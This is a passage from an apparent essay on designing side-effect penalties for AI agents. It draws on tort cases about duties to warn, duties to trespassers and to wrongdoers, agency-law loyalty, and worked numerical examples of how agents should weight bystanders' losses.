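The majority's reasons were mostly practical. California had 315,143 people on probation in 1977. The majority reasoned that if agencies warned the public about every violent offender who had made a general threat, people would soon stop paying attention, and the warnings would make it harder for released offenders to rebuild their lives. It also borrowed a calculation from a law review. If one person in 1,000 will kill, and a test can tell killers from other people with 95 per cent accuracy, then among 100,000 people the test will identify 95 of the 100 killers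 but also flag 4,995 harmless people.

Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He thought that the county owed care to any foreseeable victim, and that its ability to identify the victim affected only what reasonable care required. He pointed out that a doctor must warn a patient whose medication makes driving dangerous, even though the doctor can't identify the pedestrians at risk. The county could at least have told James's mother, who might then have kept him away from small children. The majority doubted that she would have warned her neighbours and thought it speculative that she would have watched him constantly.

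Tobriner's dissent is the better guide for a side-effect penalty. In the law review's example, a flagged person has about a 1.9 per cent chance of killing someone. If a death counts as a loss of 10,000, a measure certain to prevent it is worth about 187 on average. Confining the person would not be justified if confinement counts as a loss of 1,000. Telling his mother, which counts as a loss of 5, would be worth it even if she had only a 1 in 10 chance of preventing the death. The calculation does not use the victim's name, although knowing it can make a warning more effective.

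The calculation can also account for the majority's concern about too many warnings. The agent gets credit only for warnings that improve somebody's prospects, so it earns nothing for a warning that people ignore. But the designer's value functions must reflect how people respond to the fiftieth warning as well as to the first.

### Escaped trainees and an uncaught murderer

English judges have also limited these duties to a narrow group of possible victims. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), trainees from a Borstal, a custodial institution for young offenders, were working on Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour. One night seven of them escaped, took a yacht and collided with another, which they boarded and damaged further. The owners of the second yacht sued the Home Office, which was responsible for the officers supervising the trainees. The judges had to assume that the three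 officers in charge had gone to bed, against their instructions. The Home Office argued that such officers could never owe the public a duty to control trainees. The House of Lords rejected this argument and allowed the claim to go to trial.

Lord Reid noted that all seven trainees had criminal records, that five had escaped from Borstals before, and that many boats were moored nearby, so the officers should have expected them to take a boat. He thought that when another person's free choice contributes to the damage, the original carelessness counts as the cause only if that choice was very likely, not merely foreseeable. For example, winning the lottery is a foreseeable result of buying a ticket, but not a probable one.

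Lord Diplock limited the officers' duty to owners whose property was near the place of detention and likely to be taken or damaged by a fugitive. Everyone runs some risk from criminals, including those lawfully released from prison, and ordinarily only the criminal has to pay for the damage. Escape creates an extra risk for people nearby, because a fugitive may steal whatever he needs to avoid recapture. These owners could sue if officers carelessly disobeyed instructions, but not over a relaxed regime that the Home Office had reasonably adopted to help trainees reform.

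The children in *Thompson* were in particular danger because of where they lived, so they may meet Lord Diplock's test of an extra risk to people nearby. But the county had deliberately released James, and Lord Diplock would have treated a release as a policy decision unless it was wholly unreasonable.

The House of Lords later rejected a claim against police who had failed to catch a murderer. According to e-lawresources' *Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire*, Peter Sutcliffe committed 13 murders and eight attempted murders over five years. Jacqueline Hill was his last victim, and her mother claimed that the police had been careless in trying to find and detain him. The Lords held that the police owed no duty of care. The study notes in tutor2u's *Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2020) attribute the result to a lack of proximity between the police and the victim. Lord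 Keith contrasted Hill with the yacht owners, because the police had never had Sutcliffe in custody and she was one of a vast number of women who might have been at risk.

The House of Lords reaffirmed the principle in 2008. LCCSA's *Chief Constable of Hertfordshire v Van Colle* (2008) summarises it as a rule that, without special circumstances, the police owe individuals no duty of care to protect them from criminals. One judgment in the House of Lords' *Chief Constable of The Hertfordshire Police V Van Colle* acknowledges that some people with very good reason to complain about the police would therefore have no remedy in negligence.

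### Control, knowledge and the size of the group

The table compares these cases with *Michael*, the case of the woman whose emergency call the police gave too low a priority.

| Defendant | Tie to the dangerous person | What the defendant knew | People at risk | Duty to protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists in *Tarasoff* | Treated him | He meant to kill | One identifiable woman | Yes |
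| Police in *Tarasoff* | Briefly detained him | The psychologist wanted him confined | The same woman | No duty to warn |
| County in *Thompson* | Had custody until it released him | He meant to kill a local child | Children in one neighbourhood | No duty to warn |
| Officers in *Dorset Yacht* | Had custody | Past escapes, boats nearby | Owners of nearby boats | Yes, on the assumed facts |
| Police in *Hill* | None | A murderer was at large | Very many women | No |
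| Police in *Michael* | None | A threat to kill the caller | One named woman | No |

In these cases, knowing about a danger did not create a duty without a special relationship. The police in *Michael* knew who was in danger and from whom, but they owed the victim no duty. The relationship also has to involve some continuing responsibility for the dangerous person, not just momentary power over him. The campus police had more physical control over Poddar than his therapists did, but only the therapists had taken him on as a patient. Once there was a special relationship, the courts considered how many people were in danger and whether the defendant could do anything useful for them.

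Control, knowledge and group size belong in different parts of an agent's penalty. Control affects whom the agent should get credit for protecting. Knowledge affects the probability of harm. Group size affects which precautions work and how burdensome they are, but it is not a reason to give anyone less weight. A robot has a stronger reason to close a gate if doing so protects 1,000 people than if it protects only one.

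### Giving credit for help

A designer can copy the difference between strangers and people in a special relationship by adding a second number, β, for each person. In the combined formula, each person's term becomes

min(Vᵢⱼ(s′), Vᵢⱼ(b)) + βᵢ · max(0, Vᵢⱼ(s′) − Vᵢⱼ(b))

where b is again the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. The first part counts losses, as before. The second adds a share βᵢ of any gain. If βᵢ is 0, the agent gets no credit for helping that person, and if it is 1, the term reduces to Vᵢⱼ(s′), which is how Equation 5 counts everyone. The compromise of counting gains at a tenth amounts to setting β at 0.1 for everybody. A designer following tort law would give strangers a β of 0 and people in a special relationship a β of 1. This formula, too, is a proposal that no experiment has tested.

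Suppose a passenger collapses on a driverless bus. Driving to a hospital takes the bus 10 steps and delays each of 20 other passengers by 10 steps, so the total loss is 210. If the trip saves the sick passenger an expected loss of 1,000, the bus goes to the hospital when β is 1. If the sick person is instead a stranger on the pavement with a β of 0.1, the same gain counts as 100, and the bus stays on its route. It still phones for an ambulance, which it would not do if β were 0.

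Section 40's limit to risks within the relationship matters here too. If the bus got full credit for every improvement in a passenger's life, it might take her past her stop to a doctor she doesn't want to see. The designer should therefore count only gains that are part of carrying passengers safely, such as treatment for someone who collapses on board.

An agent's control over a dangerous person should raise β for that person's likely victims. For example, a robot might watch a hostel for young offenders at night, on an island with boats moored offshore. Without a patrol, there is a 50 per cent chance that the residents will escape and cause the boat owners a loss of 40. A patrol costs 5 and cuts the chance to 5 per cent, which saves the owners 18 on average. If the owners' β is 0, the penalty gives the robot no reason to patrol, because the owners would have faced the same risk if it had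 done nothing. If their β is 1, the robot patrols, because the expected saving of 18 exceeds the cost of 5.

The robot could also lock the residents in their rooms. Suppose this makes escape impossible, saving the owners 20, but imposes a burden of 1 on the robot and 3 on each of the seven residents. The total burden is 22, so the patrol is better. If the designer gave the residents a weight of 0, the robot would lock them in. People under an agent's control therefore need weights of their own, however dangerous they are. Lord Diplock recognised that the trainee himself had the most direct interest in how officers controlled him. He thought courts had no common measure for comparing that interest with the owners', but a designer has to choose one.

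The penalty needs no separate rule to reflect Lord Diplock's distinction between the general risk of crime and the extra risk from an escape. If a resident will steal from somebody on the mainland after his release, whatever the robot does, the loss is the same in both states that the formula compares, so it cancels out and only the extra risk remains. The penalty would cover some people whom Lord Diplock excluded, such as a distant shopkeeper robbed by a resident on the run. He excluded them because he thought it arbitrary to compensate them while other victims of crime got nothing, but that is no reason for the robot to ignore them.

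Only some of the duties that come from starting to help need a higher β. The formula already counts the loss when an agent displaces another helper and then withdraws, as on the icy road. It doesn't count the harm in the careless electrician's case, because the light would have fallen anyway if he had never come and nobody else had fixed it. The designer of a repair robot should therefore give the shop's customers a β of 1 for the fault that the robot has agreed to repair.

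### When the dangerous person is a user

Whether AI developers have a special relationship with their users is much less clear. Fathom, an AI governance advocacy group, describes the tort precedents on AI as relatively thin. It reports that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* a court allowed a negligence claim to proceed from a mother who alleges that her son became harmfully dependent on a role-playing chatbot and that this led to his suicide. The court relied on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks and created a foreseeable danger by releasing the product. It did not decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

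The person who died in *Garcia* was the user. If a user attacked someone else, a victim suing the developer would have to address the fact that the user chose to commit violence. The victim could argue, as in *Garcia*, that the developer created the danger by releasing the product, and could cite Lord Reid's view that another person's crime does not excuse carelessness that made the crime likely. The victim could also argue that the developer had a relationship with the user like those in section 41. A chatbot company may know as much about a user's intentions as a therapist does, and it can close the user's account. But it has not accepted the user as a patient or held the user in custody, so a court might think its position is closer to that of the campus police.

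An AI service also deals with far more people than a therapist does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has 10 million users, that 100 of them will kill someone, and that it screens their messages with a test that has the 95 per cent accuracy from *Thompson*. The test will flag 95 killers and about 500,000 other people. Each flagged user then has roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing, so a report would save only about 2 units on average, even if reports always prevented the death. If a report does 5 units of harm, mostly through lost privacy and wasted police time, reporting everyone flagged does more harm than good. But if a user names a victim and describes a plan, and the chance rises to 1 in 100, the expected saving is 100 units and the report is worth making. The named victim matters here as evidence that the threat is serious, not because other victims deserve less protection.

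An agent's reason to refuse to help with the attack doesn't depend on a special relationship. If it looks up the victim's address for the user, it contributes to the harm, so the ordinary penalty for losses applies.

### Loyalty to the user

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, requires an agent to act loyally for the benefit of the person it represents, known as the principal. If an AI agent owed its user the same loyalty, a side-effect penalty might seem to breach it, because the penalty makes the agent give weight to everyone else.

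Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that developers should train AI agents to be loyal, by which they mean maximising the principal's benefit above all else. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a record player for under $500, and it finds identical ones at $425 and $450. If it buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller, the user stays within budget but may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai also see a conflict with loyalty if the agent pays more because its training favours a seller committed to ending animal cruelty.

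But they recommend loyalty "except when the actions violate the law", and a principal cannot authorise an agent to break it. Agency law also protects the third parties with whom an agent deals. An agent who doesn't disclose that it is acting for somebody else can be personally liable on the contract. A third party who loses money because an agent exceeded its authority can sue the agent. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables to resell them. If nobody turns up, the restaurant may not be able to find anyone to hold responsible. They want developers to teach agents, as part of honesty training, to disclose whom they represent.

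These rules protect people who do business with the agent, such as the restaurant. They don't protect a pedestrian whom a delivery robot knocks down, because she has made no deal. Tort law protects her, and a human courier can't escape liability for careless driving by saying that the customer wanted the parcel quickly. But the exception for illegal acts doesn't cover the many harmful acts that are legal. The agent that cancelled another team's meeting to free a room for its user probably did nothing unlawful, so a designer who relied on that exception alone would leave the team unprotected.

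Most of the conflict disappears if the penalty counts only strangers' losses. When the agent buys the $425 record player, the other seller is no worse off than if the agent had never gone shopping, so the penalty doesn't interfere with the cheaper purchase. A high β for sellers would interfere, because the agent would earn credit by spending its user's money to benefit them. Loyalty is therefore a good reason to keep β low for strangers, but not to give their losses less weight. Buying from the seller committed to animal welfare may be reasonable, but the agent should tell the user about the price difference and let the user decide.

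The therapists in *Tarasoff* similarly objected that patients will not speak openly if therapists may repeat what they hear. The Supreme Court of California accepted that confidentiality is important but held that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Even then, a therapist may reveal a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and must do so discreetly and protect the patient's privacy as far as possible. Loyalty to the patient therefore still limits how the therapist protects the victim. An agent can follow the same approach if it gives full weight to the user's loss of privacy, so that it chooses the least intrusive precaution that works.

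An agent's user is not always its principal. Riedl and Desai describe the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the company's models should behave. It ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with the platform's first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. In one of its examples, a seller's assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe the seller's own. The assistant is acting for the seller, and the user is the third party.

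This ranking determines whose instructions the model follows, not whose losses count. Bystanders give no instructions, so the ranking doesn't include them. Riedl and Desai also note that developers have trained their models mainly to be helpful, honest and harmless in conversation, focusing on the user and the model's provider rather than third parties. An agent that acts in the world needs a separate list of protected parties, and a person's place on that list should depend on their relationship with the agent. For instance, a shopper using a store's assistant should get the protection that a business owes its customers, even though the assistant works for the store.

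Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn against applying agency law directly to software. They use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for technical means. Threats of liability discipline human agents but not programs, so Desai and Riedl rely partly on the interfaces through which software makes purchases, which can require proof of identity and the ability to pay. These checks work best for commerce. A delivery robot can injure a pedestrian without making a purchase, so her protection has to come from how the robot chooses its actions.

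## What is owed to trespassers

Carriers and shops owe their customers more protection than a stranger gets, and someone who enters land without permission gets less. For well over a century, English and American judges decided how much care an occupier (whoever controls the land) owed an injured person by sorting entrants into three classes:

- **Invitees**, such as shoppers, came on business that interested the occupier. Under *Indermaur v Dames* (1866), they could expect reasonable care against unusual dangers that the occupier knew of or ought to have known of.
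- **Licensees**, such as dinner guests, had permission but brought no business. They could expect a warning of hidden dangers that the occupier knew about.
- **Trespassers** had neither permission nor a legal right to be there, and could expect almost nothing.

The House of Lords settled in *Addie v Dumbreck* (1929) that landowners owe trespassers very little. A Scottish colliery company dumped ash in a field where it knew children often played, despite its attempts to drive them off. A four-year-old boy was sitting on the cover of an unguarded iron wheel when the company started the machinery, which dragged him in and killed him. Viscount Dunedin said that an owner must not injure a trespasser maliciously, or act so recklessly that it amounts to the same thing. The claim failed because the people running the wheel did not know the boy was there.

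Many judges found the rule harsh and looked for ways round it. If an occupier had put up with trespassers for long enough, a court might find that he had silently given them permission, which made them licensees. If he had left out something both dangerous and tempting to children, a court might treat him as having invited them in.

### Common humanity and the 1984 Act

The House of Lords abandoned the *Addie* rule in *British Railways Board v. Herrington* (1972). A six-year-old boy had crossed a broken fence from a public meadow at Mitcham and touched a live electric rail, which burned him severely. The fence had sagged to within about ten inches of the ground and had probably been that way for months. Seven weeks before the accident, a station master's office had passed on a report of children on the line. All five judges held the railway liable, although it had not intended any harm and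 Lord Morris doubted that its inaction was even reckless.

Lord Reid said the duty should still be lower than usual because an occupier has trespassers forced on him, whereas a driver chooses to go among the public. A driver must drive as well as a competent person would, but an occupier need only do what a humane person with his own knowledge, skill and resources would do. Lord Reid said trespassers "must take the occupier as they find him," so a landowner with little money and no staff may be excused for leaving a gap in a fence that a railway must mend. Lord Diplock added that an occupier need not inspect his land for signs of trespassers. But once he knows facts that make their presence likely, he cannot avoid the duty by failing to draw the obvious conclusion.

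The judges described the duty in such different terms that, two months later, the Lord Chancellor asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to consider the subject. The *Occupiers' Liability Act 1984* eventually followed. Parliament had already merged invitees and licensees, and under the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1957* an occupier owes all lawful visitors the same "common duty of care". Under section 1(3) of the 1984 Act, an occupier owes a duty to someone who is not a visitor if three conditions hold:

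- **(a)** he knows about the danger, or has good reason to think there is one;
- **(b)** he knows that the person is near the danger or may come near it, or has good reason to think so;
- **(c)** it is reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect him to give the person some protection against the risk.

The occupier must then take reasonable care to see that the danger does not injure the person, and a warning is sometimes enough. He owes no duty for risks that the person willingly accepted, and he is not liable under the Act for damage to property.

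Under condition (c), an occupier may owe a trespasser much less than a visitor. The Law Commission gave the example of a house with a stair missing during repairs. The occupier should warn a guest about it, but the Commission thought it entirely unreasonable to expect him to protect a burglar.

### Two dives

Two cases from 2003 show how English courts apply the conditions. In the Court of Appeal's *Donoghue v Folkestone Properties Ltd*, a professional diver left a pub and dived from a harbour slipway shortly after midnight on 27 December 1997. About two feet of water covered a row of heavy timbers on which boats could rest at low tide. He hit his head on one and broke his neck. The harbour's owner knew that children swam from the slipway in summer, and the trial judge held that it should have put up a sign warning of hidden objects. The judge found the diver mostly to blame and awarded him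 a quarter of his damages.

The Court of Appeal dismissed the claim because it failed condition (b). The trial judge had thought it enough that trespassers sometimes swam there, but the company had no reason to expect anybody in the water on a midwinter night. Lord Phillips reasoned that if the company had posted a guard on the slipway and sent him home during the hours when nobody was likely to swim, it could hardly have been in breach of duty. The diver's barrister replied that a sign, unlike a guard, would have stayed up all year. Lord Phillips answered that how long a duty lasts cannot depend on how it is met.

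An agent that has to choose the precautions themselves would reach a different result for the sign. Suppose a sign costs 10 to put up and would save summer swimmers an expected loss of 50 and winter swimmers 0.01. The agent puts up the sign for the summer swimmers, and it is still there in December. The trial judge found that such a sign would have dissuaded the diver. If the agent instead employed a guard at 1 a day, it would stop doing so for the winter, as in Lord Phillips's example. The agent doesn't need a special rule about seasons if the probability it assigns to someone being present changes with the time of year.

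The other case concerned an 18-year-old man who broke his neck diving from a standing position into a shallow part of a lake in a Congleton park. Litigation Letter's *Liability to trespasser* reports that the council had made the lake by flooding a quarry and that families used its beaches in hot weather. Notices prohibited swimming, but many people ignored them. The Court of Appeal had found the park's two councils one-third responsible, according to Estates Gazette's *Lords rule on duty owed to trespassers*, and the House of Lords unanimously reversed the decision in *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003).

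A swimming campaign's page, *Extracts from the House of Lords Judgement*, reproduces Lord Hoffmann's reasons. The lake was no more dangerous than any other open water, so the risk came from what Tomlinson chose to do rather than from the state of the premises. Lord Hoffmann also thought that condition (c) failed, because the danger was obvious and the only further precaution was to destroy the beaches, which most visitors used harmlessly. He added that the council would not have had to do more for a lawful visitor, so Tomlinson did not lose merely because he was a trespasser.

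A side-effect penalty can reach Lord Hoffmann's result without giving swimmers a lower weight. Suppose people make 40,000 visits a year to the beaches and each lost visit counts as a loss of 1. If one swimmer breaks his neck every 20 years and the injury counts as 50,000, the expected loss from keeping the beaches open is 2,500 a year, compared with 40,000 from closing them. The swimmers would also lose from the closure, since their own value functions include the pleasure of swimming.

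### The American rules

American courts inherited the same three classes, and the best-known break with them came from California. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest cut his hand badly on a cracked tap handle in an apartment. The tenant knew about the crack and had not warned him. Instead of relying on the classes, the California Supreme Court asked whether the person in control of the property had acted reasonably in view of the probability of injuring others. A visitor's status could still affect the answer but no longer decided it. The court also listed factors that might justify an exception to the ordinary duty of care, including foreseeability, moral blame and the burden on the defendant. It later applied that list in *Kuciemba*, the COVID-19 case.

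About half the states changed their rules over the next three decades, but most did not go as far as California. In *Nelson v. Freeland* (1998), North Carolina's highest court counted 11 jurisdictions that had dropped all three classes and 14 that had merged invitees with licensees and kept a separate rule for trespassers. North Carolina chose the narrower reform, as West Virginia did in 1999 and Iowa in 2009. Colorado's legislature, however, restored the classes in 1986, 15 years after the state's highest court had abandoned them.

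The law has treated trespassing children separately for much longer. Under section 339 of the Second Restatement, an occupier can be liable to a trespassing child for an artificial danger if he has reason to know that children are likely to come and that the danger could kill or seriously injure them. The child must also be too young to appreciate the risk, and the burden of removing the danger must be slight compared with that risk. A railway that left a fence broken beside a live rail would probably have been liable under this section too.

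The Third Restatement extends a duty of reasonable care to nearly everybody who enters land, including ordinary trespassers. Section 52 makes an exception for "flagrant" trespassers, meaning those whose intrusion is egregious, not merely conspicuous. An occupier owes them only a duty not to injure them intentionally, wilfully or wantonly, which is close to the *Addie* rule. But if a flagrant trespasser appears to be in danger and is helpless or unable to protect himself, the occupier must use reasonable care. For example, a householder is not liable in negligence to a burglar who falls because of a missing stair, but should call an ambulance if he finds the burglar unconscious.

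### Fences and spring guns

None of these reforms changed the minimum duty owed to trespassers, which judges had set in the early nineteenth century. Landowners then sometimes set spring guns, which fired when somebody walked into a wire. In *Herrington*, Lord Morris reviewed the cases about these guns. In one, a boy who had gone onto land to cut a stick recovered £120 after a gun shot him. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a trespasser lost because he knew there were guns in the wood, but the judges recognised that an owner had a duty to warn.

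The owner in *Bird v Holbrook* (1828) grew valuable tulips, and thieves had robbed him. He set a spring gun in his walled garden and deliberately posted no notice, because he wanted to catch the thief. The gun shot a young man who had climbed the wall to retrieve a stray fowl for its owner's servant, and the young man recovered damages. Chief Justice Best thought it inhuman to catch a man by means that might maim him, and another judge reasoned that an owner may not do indirectly what he could not lawfully do in person.

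*Katko v. Briney* (1971) concerned a less innocent plaintiff. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an unoccupied farmhouse in Iowa that people had repeatedly broken into. They tied a shotgun to a bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. They first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to hit an intruder's legs. Marvin Katko broke in to look for old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost much of the bone in his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award although he was there to steal.

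Parliament kept the same minimum when it gave the public a right to walk over open country in England and Wales. Occupiers of that land owe walkers no duty under the 1984 Act for risks from natural features such as rivers, or for injuries from climbing over walls and fences. But an occupier can still owe a duty if he deliberately or recklessly created a danger.

### Setting a trespasser's weight

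Most of the difference between what is owed to guests and to trespassers can be explained without giving them different weights, because trespassers are seldom there. Suppose a guest has a one-in-two chance of using the broken staircase tonight and a burglar has a one-in-5,000 chance. If either would fall one time in ten and a fall counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 5 for the guest and 0.002 for the burglar. If giving a warning counts as a loss of 1, only the guest is worth warning, even though both have a weight of 1. A designer who lowered the burglar's weight because burglars are rare would count their rarity twice.

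A lower weight can still reflect Lord Reid's point that trespassers force the relationship on the occupier, but it would not have excused the railway. If a child had a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the live rail while the fence was down, and the injury counted as 10,000, the expected loss would be 100. A weight of 0.1 would reduce that to 10, which would still justify a repair costing 3. This assumes that the agent's job includes maintaining the fence. A delivery robot that passed the gap would have caused no loss compared with inaction, and could at most earn some credit for reporting the gap.

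An occupier may build a fence to keep trespassers out, and a designer has to make sure that the side-effect penalty lets an agent build one too. A fence leaves a thief worse off than inaction would, because he can't steal the tulips. If the thief's value function includes the tulips, the agent loses reward for keeping him out, just as it lost reward in the garden experiment when the fence forced agent 3 to take the longer path. A trespasser has no claim to what he could get only by trespassing, so the designer should leave those gains out of the trespasser's value function and keep his physical safety in it.

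Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest another way to justify a fence. One version of their method rewards the agent according to which "options" others can still carry out. An option is a skill or task with a set of states from which someone can start it. They propose that the agent could give a negative weight to options whose results it dislikes. In their example, the agent might build a fence to stop a deer from eating the plants in a vegetable garden.

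This negative weight applies to what the deer can do, not to how well it fares, so it does not directly reward cruelty. But a deer with a broken leg cannot start eating the vegetables, so the formula would reward a trap as much as a fence, and the agent would choose whichever was easier. Putting a negative weight on the deer's value function would be worse, because the agent would gain from every injury. Neither weight is necessary, because the gardener's loss of vegetables is reason enough for a fence. In the garden experiment, the agent built one without any negative weights.

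The rule that injury must never be a goal therefore means that no weight can be below zero. But zero is too low for anyone the agent knows to be in danger. An agent that gave the boy in *Addie* a weight of zero would start the wheel while watching him sit on it, which even Viscount Dunedin's rule forbade. If the agent loses 1 by waiting and the boy's death counts as 10,000, any weight above 1/10,000 makes the agent wait.

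A positive weight on harm to trespassers does not by itself rule out spring guns either. Suppose an agent guards a tulip garden, and a fence costing 5 and a gun costing 1 would protect the tulips equally well. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that somebody will set off the gun this season, and the penalty for the injury is 100, the expected penalty is 2. The gun's total is then 3, so the agent would choose it over the fence.

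| Weight on intruders | Cost of the fence | Cost of the gun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | −1 |

With a weight of −1, the agent gains from setting the gun even if the garden has nothing worth stealing. With a weight of 0, it sets the gun because it is cheap. It still sets the gun with a weight of 1, because intruders are rare, and chooses the fence only if the weight is above 2. Courts do not make this calculation, and the Brineys could not have defended their shotgun by showing that break-ins were infrequent.

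A designer who wants to follow the trap cases needs a rule, separate from the sum, that excludes plans which work by injuring someone. One test is whether the plan would succeed just as well if nobody got hurt. A fence passes, and so does the live rail at Mitcham, which was there to power trains, although the railway still had to guard it. A hidden gun fails because its owner relies on it to hit somebody. The test is harder to apply to a gun with a clear notice, which might work by frightening people away. The judges in *Ilott* rejected a claim by a man who knew about the guns, but a notice would not protect a small child, and a designer has little reason to permit a gun where a fence would do.

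### An unregistered account

For a software agent, an account or process that nobody has authorised is something like a trespasser. Suppose a company's maintenance agent needs disk space one night and finds a program that has been writing files for nine days under an account missing from the company's register. The agent is considering whether to stop the program and delete its files.

The three conditions of the 1984 Act make a useful checklist:

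- **Condition (a), the danger.** The agent knows of the danger, because deleting the files would be its own act.
- **Condition (b), presence.** The recent files are reasonable grounds to believe that somebody is using the account. An empty account that nobody had opened for four years would be more like the harbour in midwinter.
- **Condition (c), reasonable protection.** The agent can pause the program, copy its files elsewhere and ask an administrator in the morning, which costs little compared with losing nine days' work.

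To put condition (c) into numbers, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the account belongs to a colleague who never registered it, and a 10 per cent chance that an intruder is using it to copy customers' records. Deleting a colleague's files counts as a loss of 100, and pausing the program overnight as a loss of 5. Copying the files counts as a loss of 2 to the agent. If the program is an intruder's and the agent leaves it running, the customers lose 500. The agent counts this loss in full because the company is responsible for their records, but doesn't count an intruder's loss of stolen files.

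| Action | Expected cost, weight of 1 on the account's user | Expected cost, weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the program and delete its files | 90 | 9 |
| Pause it and copy its files | 6.5 | 2.45 |
| Leave it running | 50 | 50 |

Pausing is best with either weight. Like a fence, it keeps a possible intruder out without destroying anything. A planted file that wipes the computer of whoever opens it would be the equivalent of a spring gun. Like the gun in *Bird*, it could easily harm someone with an innocent reason for being there.

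The same uncertainty makes negative weights especially dangerous here. If the designer gave colleagues a weight of 1 and intruders a weight of −20, the average weight on the unknown user would be −1.1. The agent would then gain on average by harming the user, who is probably a colleague.

The comparison with land fails in several ways. The 1984 Act covers only death and personal injury, so a colleague who lost nine days' work would have no claim under it. The checklist is useful for designing the agent but does not describe anyone's legal rights.

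Permission is also harder to establish. A person who climbs a wall usually knows that he has no permission, and the occupier knows whom he has invited. The maintenance agent only works for the company and relies on a register that may be out of date, so a missing entry is weak evidence of trespass. The agent should estimate the chance that an unregistered user is a colleague instead of putting all such users into the lowest class.

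Some of the reasons for asking little of occupiers do not apply to software. Lord Diplock excused an occupier from searching his land for signs of trespassers. Such a search could be a heavy burden for a farmer, but the agent can read the account's activity log in one step. The agent can also copy files and restore them, which is impossible with an injury such as a broken neck. It will therefore usually have an easy precaution available, so condition (c) will be met more often than on land.

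Warnings work less well here. A sign at the top of a slipway reaches whoever walks down it, but a program will not respond to a notice that the agent posts in its folder, so the agent has to find the person responsible, who may be asleep. Unlike Tomlinson, the colleague has not accepted an obvious risk. Someone who doesn't know about a nightly clean-up can't see the danger, and the Court of Appeal in the Folkestone case thought a duty most likely where the danger is hidden.

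The two divers endangered only themselves, whereas an intruder's program may be harming the company's customers while the agent waits for an answer. If the agent took the cases as a reason to leave the program running until morning, it would protect the intruder instead of the customers. It should pause the program at once and investigate afterwards.

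## What is owed to people injured while doing wrong

A burglar is both a trespasser and a criminal, but people also get hurt while committing crimes in places where they have every right to be, such as a public road. Courts therefore consider a plaintiff's wrongdoing separately from trespass. They respond to it in three ways:

- **No duty.** The court decides that the defendant owed this plaintiff no duty of care.
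- **Illegality defence.** The defendant may have been careless, but the plaintiff's own serious wrongdoing defeats the claim. Lawyers often call this *ex turpi causa*, from a Latin maxim meaning that no claim can arise from a wrongful act.
- **Reduced damages.** The plaintiff wins, and the court cuts the award to reflect his share of the blame.

Of the three responses, only reducing damages leaves the plaintiff with any money. In a side-effect penalty, that would resemble giving harm to the plaintiff a lower weight, and the other two responses would resemble giving it a weight of zero.

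### A burglar and two passengers

William Newbery, aged 76, slept in a brick shed on his allotment in Derbyshire to guard his belongings. At about two o'clock one morning in 1988, Mark Revill and another man tried to break in. Newbery poked a shotgun through a small hole in the door and fired, although he couldn't see who was outside. The shot passed through Revill's arm and into his chest.

Revill pleaded guilty to his offences that night and then sued. The trial judge found that Newbery had been careless, although he had not meant to hit anyone. The judge put two thirds of the blame on Revill, who had had time to plan his crime, while Newbery had woken up frightened. He cut the damages from £12,100 to £4,033, and The Independent reported widespread protests against a burglar getting anything.

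In *Revill v Newbery* (1995), the Court of Appeal upheld an award of damages to an injured burglar. Lord Justice Neill reasoned that Parliament, by passing the Occupiers' Liability Act 1984, which covers trespassers, had decided that an occupier cannot treat a burglar as an outlaw. Lord Justice Millett pointed out that if the illegality defence applied, a burglar's claim would fail however excessive the violence against him. Lord Justice Evans thought that denying a criminal compensation for an injury was a much more drastic step than denying him the proceeds of his crime.

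Passengers who took part in the driver's wrongdoing have fared worse. In *Ashton v Turner* (1981), three young men committed a burglary after an evening of drinking and fled by car. The driver crashed, and an injured passenger sued him. The judge held that participants in the crime owed one another no duty of care during the burglary and the escape.

In the Court of Appeal case *Pitts v The Personal Representatives of Mark James Hunt (Deceased) & Anor* (1990), Andrew Pitts, aged 18, was riding home from a disco behind a 16-year-old friend who was drunk, unlicensed and uninsured. They wove down the middle of the road at about 50 miles an hour, shouting and trying to frighten people, and hit a car. The friend died, and Pitts was permanently disabled.

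All three judges rejected Pitts's claim against his friend's estate. Two thought that a court could not set a standard of care for such a ride. Lord Justice Beldam relied on public policy because he doubted it was wise to suggest that drivers sometimes owe their passengers no care. The trial judge had also found Pitts wholly to blame for his own injuries, but Beldam disagreed because the statute on shared fault applies only when both sides are partly to blame. If Pitts's claim had been valid, Beldam would have halved the damages.

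### Whether the crime caused the injury

Courts later tried to explain these results by asking whether the plaintiff's crime caused his injury or merely put him in a place where someone else injured him. In the Court of Appeal's *Joyce v O'Brien & Anor* (2013), a man and his uncle stole ladders that were too long for their van. The nephew stood on the back, holding the ladders with one arm and the van with the other, while his uncle drove off at speed. The nephew fell at a corner and suffered a serious head injury.

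The nephew's claim failed. Lord Justice Elias held that a criminal's own crime causes his injury if the joint plan foreseeably exposes the participants to unusual or increased danger and that danger harms him. This getaway involved speed and an insecure load. If the uncle had attacked his nephew on the way home, the nephew could have sued.

Elias contrasted the case with *Delaney v Pickett* (2011), in which a driver and his passenger were both carrying cannabis when the driver crashed. The trial judge had found that they were transporting drugs, but the drugs had nothing to do with the bad driving, so the passenger could recover. In the Australian case *Miller v Miller* (2011), a 16-year-old girl stole a car to get home, and an older relative took the wheel and drove dangerously. She recovered only because she had twice asked him to let her out, which the court treated as leaving the joint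 crime.

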